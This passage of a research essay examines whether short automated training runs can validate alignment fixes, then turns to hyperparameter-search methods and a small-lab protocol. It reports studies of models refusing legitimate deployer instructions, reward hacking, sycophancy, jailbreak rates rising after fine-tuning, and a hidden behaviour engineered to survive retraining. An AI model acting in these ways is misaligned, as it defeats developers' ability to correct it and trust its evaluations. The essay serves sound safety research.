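An experiment can test a fix for a behaviour only on a model that already shows it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, because a score near zero might reflect a lack of ability and a score near one leaves little to improve. This rule is sensible for measuring progress, but it excludes failures that appear only in larger models. The researchers also expect some of the harder failures to appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and half-hour training runs and short tests cannot reveal those failures.

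A method can also look useless when it is tested on a small model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested a technique that trains a model on documents describing how it should behave, before the model learns to act as an assistant. The technique had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount of text up to 50 million tokens. It did change the behaviour of models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, though some of them also trained on more text.

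Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own search. Ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. They add that an idea that relies on a large model's abilities may fail on a small one.

The time limit also affected which methods agents tried. In the ten-failure study, 56% of the methods used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and 28% trained a model to prefer one answer over another. Reinforcement learning was rare, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute to the limit of 30 minutes on one GPU. The search therefore provided little evidence on whether reinforcement learning would have produced better fixes with more time.

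*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes an approach that would not fit into such a search. The approach replaced 5% of the data in a longer reinforcement-learning run with alignment tasks. The model did better than the baseline on alignment tests and at least as well on every capability test. On a software-engineering benchmark, for example, it scored 0.305 and the baseline scored 0.234.

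### Fixes that later training can undo

The ranking of two alignment fixes can reverse if developers train the model further, just as it can for changes that speed up training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so nobody knows how often their search chose a fix that would have performed worse than another after such training.

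Other studies show that later training can undo a fix even when that training has nothing to do with safety. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, and the jailbreak success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The loss was easy to prevent, since mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples returned the rate to about 2%.

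Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training contradicts the intended behaviour. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about following a set of rules for choosing ships' crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the rules and the goal of making money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the rules, the model followed the rules only 13% of the time.

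In ordinary conversation, both versions of the model could state the rules and expressed about equal agreement with them, so questions about the model's values alone would not have revealed the change. The experiment also shows that long alignment training does not by itself make behaviour durable, since these documents contained far more text than a half-hour fine-tune normally uses.

The documents' effect also depends on the training method. In a related test on another model, they raised rule-following by 34% with supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% with reinforcement learning, when the model answered without reasoning first. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) leaves open whether alignment from fine-tuning survives later reinforcement learning aimed at capability.

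*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, found that the benefit of putting alignment material into pretraining remained after later training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), earlier research also found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better. This would make brief fine-tunes especially vulnerable to later training, but the results of Baines and colleagues suggest that later contradictory examples can override even training that comes earlier and lasts longer.

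*Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that models may refuse to follow a legitimate instruction from the company that deploys them, even when further fine-tuning can weaken their safety behaviour. In some conditions, fine-tuning made this resistance stronger. A single test straight after training therefore can't show how durable a fix is.

### Why a false success is more harmful

A capability change that fails in the target run wastes computing time, but researchers can see the failure in the loss. Alignment researchers often lack such a check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to judge its safety from indirect tests, and if the tests are misleading, they may release a dangerous system before anyone notices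 the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn against counting related results as independent evidence. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, and adding more tests of the same kind cannot reduce it below that.

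The ten results in Anthropic's main study all come from small models and half-hour runs, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, conducted and judged the Petri audits. Success on ten failures is good evidence that the approach works for many kinds of behaviour, but the results share assumptions, so they are not ten independent confirmations that half an hour of training is enough.

A fix for one failure can also make another worse. *Consistency training* teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of it on 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure success, but increased sycophancy. An automated experiment that measured only reward hacking would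 miss the increase in sycophancy and count the training as a success.

The week-long searches scored ten behaviours together to guard against trade-offs between them. On the 32B model, 116 of the 340 submissions improved all ten. Help with harmful tasks got worse in 135, mostly by small amounts. This scoring can reveal trade-offs only among the behaviours it includes.

### Are measurable failures safer to delegate?

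Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that their problems are comparatively safe to give to agents because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They contrast these problems with what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which lack a clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An agent's errors on such tasks can go unnoticed, and training agents to satisfy human reviewers may leave mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

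The retitled version of the study more cautiously attributes the decision to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment" and no longer calls the benchmark objective. This is more accurate, because people still choose the benchmarks and decide what a high score means. Bowkis and colleagues place interpreting the scores among the hard-to-supervise tasks. A benchmark can show whether a fix raised a score after half an hour of training, but someone still has to judge whether the same fix would make a much larger model safe after months of further training.

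Measurement helped in the Anthropic study because Chen, Wen and Kirchner could run other benchmarks and show that methods optimised on one failed on others. They could not have checked an agent's essay on whether a future model is trustworthy in the same way.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* supports part of this argument with three case studies from the research group Arcadia Impact. The agents did badly on the least measurable task, collecting evidence for a blog post that a language model would grade. The text had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. But the metric failed in the most successful project, where the agents had to make a hidden behaviour survive further fine-tuning. Their methods reached the top score almost at once. The agents then designed harder tests and found methods that passed them, and did so again when the researchers repeated the run. Arcadia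 Impact concludes that metrics often miss what the researcher wants, even on tasks that look measurable.

Three projects are too few to show which tasks agents handle well, but together with the Anthropic results they support a narrower version of the argument. Measurable failures are safer to delegate because other people can repeat the test and find mistakes, although a good score doesn't settle whether a model is safe. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, this advantage disappears for failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

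Some supporters of automation think measurable work can make the harder questions easier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith proposes having agents run many experiments to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI research. *Alignment is not solved* also presents an optimistic view of gradual automation but notes that tasks such as judging which research is worth doing could become a bottleneck.

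The reliability of short runs is one evaluation problem that agents could study in this way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest working out which quick measurements predict the results of long experiments. To do that for alignment fixes, researchers would need a set of fixes with effects measured both after half an hour and after extensive further training. The ten-failure study provides only the half-hour measurements.

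## Experiment designs that reduce the bias

Researchers can still use short runs for most of the search if they use longer runs to decide which changes to adopt. Each remedy corrects only some of the biases, so it is worth the extra resources only where those biases matter.

| Source of bias | Remedy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs favour fast starters | Train some candidates for longer | Grows with training time |
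| The learning rate suits only search runs | Retune at the new length | Three runs instead of one |
| Lucky seeds | Rerun the finalists and the incumbent | One run per extra seed |
| Luck with the validation text | Score the final programs on held-out text | A few minutes |
| A change helps only alongside others | Undo kept changes one at a time | One run per change |
| Small and large models differ | Repeat the comparison in a larger model | Twice the time per token for twice the parameters |

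Running more seeds can make a wrong choice more likely if the short budget favors the wrong candidate. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.002 BPB after five minutes, and the standard deviation between seeds is also 0.002. One run of each identifies the candidate that is better at five minutes 76% of the time, and four runs of each raise this to 92%. If that candidate is worse in the target run, the extra seeds have raised the chance of a wrong choice from 76% to 92%. *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general result that more precise measurements help only if the better candidate is already ahead on average.

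### Successive halving

*Successive halving* gives every candidate a short run, drops the weaker ones, and gives the rest a longer run. The original version drops half each time, but many users keep only the best third and triple the training time. With 27 candidates, the rounds are as follows.

| Round | Candidates | Minutes each | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 2.25 |
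| 3 | 3 | 45 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 135 | 2.25 |

The total is 9 GPU-hours, compared with about 61 for training all 27 candidates for 135 minutes.

These figures assume that every round trains from scratch and completes its own learning-rate schedule. Continuing the earlier runs instead would take only 6.75 GPU-hours, but with a schedule planned for 135 minutes, the learning rate would still be high at the end of the first rounds. Comparisons made then would favour low learning rates, as they do in other unfinished runs.

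A compromise is to hold the learning rate constant for the first four-fifths of each round, save the weights, and then lower the rate for the last fifth. The next round continues from the saved weights, which brings the total to 7.2 GPU-hours. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* found that adding such a decay to constant-rate runs largely preserved the ranking of warmup lengths, though other settings may behave differently.

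*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains when an early ranking is reliable. Suppose the gap between each candidate's current and final loss has an upper limit that shrinks during training. Once that limit is less than half the difference between two candidates' final losses, their current order must match their final order. Candidates therefore need longer runs when they learn slowly or their final losses are close.

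Successive halving works well if poor candidates soon look poor, but it can drop a candidate whose advantage appears later. In the earlier example of crossing curves, the larger model catches up only after 45 minutes. If nine of the other candidates are ahead of it after five minutes, the first round removes it permanently.

Guan and colleagues found conditions that make this mistake likely. In a benchmark of neural-network designs for image recognition, the candidates' losses started close together and separated only later. Models that ended with lower losses tended to be larger, and their validation losses fluctuated more in the first few passes through the data. Choosing by training loss instead of validation loss improved the final test accuracy by 0.72 percentage points on average. The choice would probably matter less in a short language-model run that sees each piece of text only once,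 because the two losses are much more alike in such a run.

### Hyperband and several starting lengths

A researcher using successive halving has to decide how many candidates to start with. *Hyperband* tries several numbers by running successive halving repeatedly, each time with fewer new candidates and a longer first round. Li and colleagues call each run a *bracket*. With a minimum budget of five minutes per candidate and a maximum of 135, there are four brackets.

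| First run lasts | Candidates in successive rounds | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 9 |
| 15 minutes | 12, 4, 1 | 8.25 |
| 45 minutes | 6, 2 | 9 |
| 135 minutes | 4 | 9 |

Hyperband tests 49 candidates in about 35 GPU-hours and returns the one with the lowest loss. It will probably drop a candidate that moves ahead only after 45 minutes if that candidate is in one of the first two brackets. In the third bracket, the candidate may be close enough to the leaders to take one of the two places in the next round. In the last bracket, it gets a full run whatever its early loss.

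This protection depends on a good slow starter being assigned to one of the last brackets. If one proposal in ten is a good slow starter, the last bracket has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and the last two brackets together have a 65% chance.

An agent could improve these odds by sending changes that are likely to start slowly, such as a larger model or a larger batch, straight to the longer brackets. The theoretical guarantees would then no longer strictly apply. Li and colleagues allow any method of proposing candidates as long as their quality follows a fixed distribution, but an agent's proposals change as it learns from results.

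Hyperband's last bracket is ordinary random search with full-length runs, which limits the damage when early results mislead. *DEHB* (2021), which describes a later variant, notes that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search. In this example the factor is about four, because the last bracket gets about a quarter of the time. *DEHB* also notes that standard Hyperband does not learn from earlier candidates, which an agent can do.

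Li and colleagues tested the brackets on a small digit-recognition network and averaged the results over 70 trials. The best bracket was between the one with the shortest first runs and the one with only full runs, and Hyperband did almost as well. On two of three larger image tasks, repeating the bracket with the shortest first runs beat every other method, including Hyperband. On all three, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. Early stopping can therefore save a great deal of time, but these results come from tuning a fixed list of hyperparameters on small image networks, while an agent can also change the architecture.

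### Predicting the end of a learning curve

A researcher can also train each candidate for several lengths, fit a curve to its losses, and choose the candidate with the lowest predicted loss in the target run. This can keep a slow starter that the researcher would reject based on any ranking of short runs.

Let $t$ again be training time in units of five minutes, and suppose the loss follows $L(t)=E+a\,t^{-1/2}$. Complete runs of 5 and 20 minutes are then enough to find $E$ and $a$. The predicted loss after 135 minutes, where $t=27$, is

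$$\hat L(27) \approx 1.62\,L(4) - 0.62\,L(1).$$

For the two crossing recipes, this correctly predicts that the slow starter will win by 0.021 BPB.

If each measured loss has seed noise $\sigma$, the predicted loss has noise of about $1.7\sigma$. With runs of 5 and 10 minutes instead, the noise would be about $3.3\sigma$, because errors in the slope grow over a longer extrapolation.

A curve of the wrong shape can cause larger prediction errors than noise. If the slow recipe's true exponent were 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.5, the formula would predict a loss of 1.058 BPB, but the true loss would be 1.030. Fitting the exponent as well requires at least three run lengths, and a fourth is needed to check the fit.

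*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers fitted curves to the first 120 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion for four learning rates. Three predictions were accurate. At the lowest rate, the model was learning so slowly that its loss had not begun to level off, and the fitted curve kept falling too steeply. The method therefore overestimated how much a model with too low a learning rate would improve, even though it extrapolated to less than twice the training length.

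Extrapolation works better when researchers know what kind of trade-off to expect. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* derived a formula for how much warmup raises the loss early in training and lowers it later. The paper fitted this formula to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warmup lengths for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The resulting losses were on average only 0.0016 higher than with the best length tested, compared with 0.0126 and 0.0138 for two common rules of thumb. Fitting the differences in loss between candidates worked better than fitting each candidate's loss, partly because subtraction removes the loss floor they share. There is usually no such formula for an agent's new architecture, and candidates with different architectures may not share a floor.

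Other methods predict a run's outcome from its early part. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) describes early work by Domhan and colleagues, who combined several curve shapes and stopped a run if it seemed unlikely to beat the best run so far. Klein and colleagues replaced the fixed shapes with a neural network that also estimates how uncertain its prediction is.

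For language models, a falling learning rate bends the loss curve and makes such predictions harder. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling with Collapse* that the curve's shape depends on the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and how long AdamW effectively averages its updates. That averaging time depends on learning rate, weight decay, batch size and amount of data. When they matched all three factors and divided each model's losses by its final loss, models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters followed nearly the same curve.

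A finished small run can then serve as a reference. If its loss halfway through was 1.10 times its final loss, and a larger model's loss is 2.86 halfway through its own run, the larger model should finish at about 2.60. But an agent that changes the weight decay or the schedule also changes the shape of the loss curve, so the old reference no longer applies. Bergsma and colleagues contrast their method with the common practice of judging curves by eye. The developers of the Falcon language model, for instance, chose its learning rate by continuing whichever run had the lowest loss after warmup.

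### Checks before accepting or rejecting a change

A new learning rate can affect the loss more than the change under test does. *Dobb* (2026), which tests an optimizer for language models, found that a rate wrong by a factor of two raised the final loss by about 0.009, three times the seed noise of 0.003. A rate wrong by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ raised it by only about 0.002. Trying three rates, each double the last, is therefore usually enough to get close to the best one, provided the best is not at the edge of the range.

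The incumbent needs the same tuning as the new program. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) recommends comparing *tuning curves*, which show the best score a program reaches as the number of tested settings grows. Comparing both programs after the same number of trials will reveal whether the new one wins only because the agent tried more settings for it. For comparisons between datasets, using very low learning rates in the small runs may be a substitute for full tuning that takes less compute.

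Retuning every edit would triple the length of the search, so it makes more sense to retune only changes a researcher is about to adopt and rejected changes that had a good reason to work. The same applies to repeated seeds. Stricter acceptance tests did not improve the loops that rewrote instructions, but a researcher about to spend hours on a target run needs a more reliable answer than is needed during a search. Guan and colleagues found that averaging three seeds improved the models chosen by early stopping by up to about half a percentage point on image tasks, but this also triples the compute for each candidate.

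The incumbent should get new runs whenever a candidate does, so that an old lucky score does not block a real improvement. The final comparison should also use the held-out text. If the winner loses on that text and the researcher then picks the runner-up, the text has become part of the selection set.

Finally, the log should record the conditions of each test: model size, training tokens, batch size, learning-rate schedule, hardware and number of seeds. "Weight decay of 0.05 helps" could then become "Weight decay of 0.05 lowers BPB by 0.004 in a 50-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, with one seed". When any of these conditions changes a lot, the agent should test the finding again. In the ten-week image-recognition project, the agent kept three outdated settings until a person told it to retune.

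There is some evidence that agents can use labels giving the model size and amount of data behind each result. In tests by Guo and colleagues, an untrained agent's average regret rose from 0.247 to 0.302 when it no longer saw labelled results from smaller experiments.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Suppose a laboratory has 9 GPU-hours to find the best program for a 135-minute run. It can train 4 candidates for the full time or 108 candidates for five minutes each. Training more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is excellent, but five-minute scores are less reliable for identifying it.

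If the scores at both lengths follow a normal distribution, the selected candidate's expected advantage in the long run is

$$\rho\,\kappa_n\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' long-run scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between their short-run and long-run scores, and $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum from the winner's-curse formula.

| Minutes per run | Candidates | $\kappa_n$ | Correlation needed to match four full runs |
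|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 36 | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| 45 | 12 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 135 | 4 | 1.03 | 1 |

Short runs can be worthwhile even if the correlation is fairly weak, because they allow many more candidates. But longer runs are better if they raise the correlation enough. If the correlation is 0.5 at five minutes and 0.9 at 45, the expected advantage is 1.3 standard deviations for the short runs and 1.5 for the 12 longer ones.

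The calculation assumes that the agent has 108 different ideas, but real agents often propose variations on a few. An average correlation can also hide a consistent error for one kind of change. For example, an agent using short runs might rank learning rates well but still reject every larger model. Chen and colleagues compared run lengths, but their results do not settle the choice because they searched for the smallest model rather than the lowest loss.

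Automated experiment loops rarely collect the data needed to estimate the correlation between short-run and long-run results, because they usually give longer runs only to changes that did well in short ones. Giving longer runs to a few randomly chosen rejected changes would help estimate how often rejected changes would have succeeded. The choice has to be random because changes that narrowly failed are not typical of all rejected changes.

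### How well agents choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how efficiently agents choose experiments. Its eight research tasks cover areas such as pretraining language models, selecting data and fine-tuning. The agent under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 GPU.

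The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and the agent needs 10, the agent's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final improvement over a simple baseline was only 1.14 times the experts', so its main advantage was speed. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary.

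In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored single-run gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, a weakness that matters when runs are short and noisy. A laboratory should therefore instruct its agents to repeat runs.

The agents were also less efficient without a clear score to improve. When the researchers hid the validation data and the scoring method in versions of four tasks, the multipliers of the two tested models fell to 49% and 40% of their normal values. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The weaker model usually built its own test from part of its training data, but that test often predicted the real score poorly.

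TasteVal does not test whether a finding transfers beyond the task. An agent must produce its final model within the same 40 GPU-hours it uses for experiments, so it may have to predict the result of a longer run from shorter ones, but the benchmark does not measure this skill separately. The validation and test data come from the same source, and no task retests a finding in a much larger model. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore means faster progress on a given score, which could include faster discovery of changes that help only at the task's scale.

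The successful submissions mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the agents' final submissions and found none with a structural component new to the literature. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how efficiently agents could find and test a new architecture, which is particularly hard to judge from small runs.

### A protocol for a small laboratory

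The following protocol is for a laboratory that has one GPU, starts with a program that trains a model of about 50 million parameters, and plans to train a somewhat larger model. It adapts the staged approach of Chavarro Polania. Every run completes its learning-rate schedule.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure seed noise | 6 of 5 minutes and 3 of 45 minutes | 2.75 |
| 2. Search | 96 of 5 minutes | 8 |
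| 3. First check | 15 of 15 minutes | 3.75 |
| 4. Retune | 15 of 45 minutes | 11.25 |
| 5. Longer training | 9 of 135 minutes | 20.25 |
| 6. Larger model | 4 of 270 minutes | 18 |
| Total | | 64 |

This takes less than three days, excluding start-up time. At $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, it costs $160.

1. Train the starting program with several seeds. The spread of the scores shows which gains could be due to chance.
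2. Let the agent run its usual keep-or-discard loop overnight. Keep the held-out text on another machine.
3. Test 12 programs: the final one, seven versions that each undo one kept change, and four that each add one rejected change. Choose two of the rejected changes because they are likely to start slowly and two at random. Train the starting program three more times for comparison. If the agent kept more than seven changes, undo some of them in groups or use a factorial design.
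4. Take the three best programs and the best of the four with a rejected change, even if its score is poor. Train these and the starting program at three learning rates: the original, half of it and a quarter of it. The scaling rules suggest dividing the rate by two to three for runs nine times as long.
5. Train the two best programs and the starting program with three new seeds each. Divide the learning rates from stage 4 by about 1.5, because the runs are three times as long. Choose the winner by validation loss, then score it and the starting program on the held-out text.
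6. Double the number of parameters in the winner and the starting program, and train both on as many tokens as in stage 5, with two seeds each. Use the same rule to rescale both programs' settings.

On an A100, a 135-minute run would process about 108 tokens per parameter, compared with four in a search run. That is more than the 80 tokens per parameter at which learning-rate choices began to transfer consistently in *Anytime Pretraining*.

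The number of seeds limits how small a gain the laboratory can detect. In Chavarro Polania's 60-minute tests, with four seeds per program, the difference between the top two programs had a standard error of 0.0010 BPB. With similar noise and three seeds, the standard error would be about 0.0012, so stage 5 could not reliably detect a gain of 0.001. The laboratory would need more seeds to detect a gain that small, or could decide that it is not worth the time.

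Stages 5 and 6 also help locate the cause of a failure. If the winner is ahead after 15 minutes but behind after 135, the likely cause is longer training or the new learning rate. If it loses only in the larger model, the likely cause is the model's size or the rule for rescaling the settings. One more run of each program at a different learning rate would help distinguish these causes and would take another 9 GPU-hours.

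A laboratory that plans to use the same model size can skip stage 6 and spend 46 GPU-hours. One that plans to use a much larger model should test an additional size, because a test with twice the parameters cannot show what happens with a hundred times as many.

Testing the two randomly chosen rejects in stage 3 adds only half a GPU-hour to each search, and after ten searches the laboratory will have tested 20. If none of them helped in 15-minute runs, probably fewer than 14% of all rejected changes would help at that run length. Finding out how many of the 20 would help after 135 minutes would take another 45 GPU-hours.
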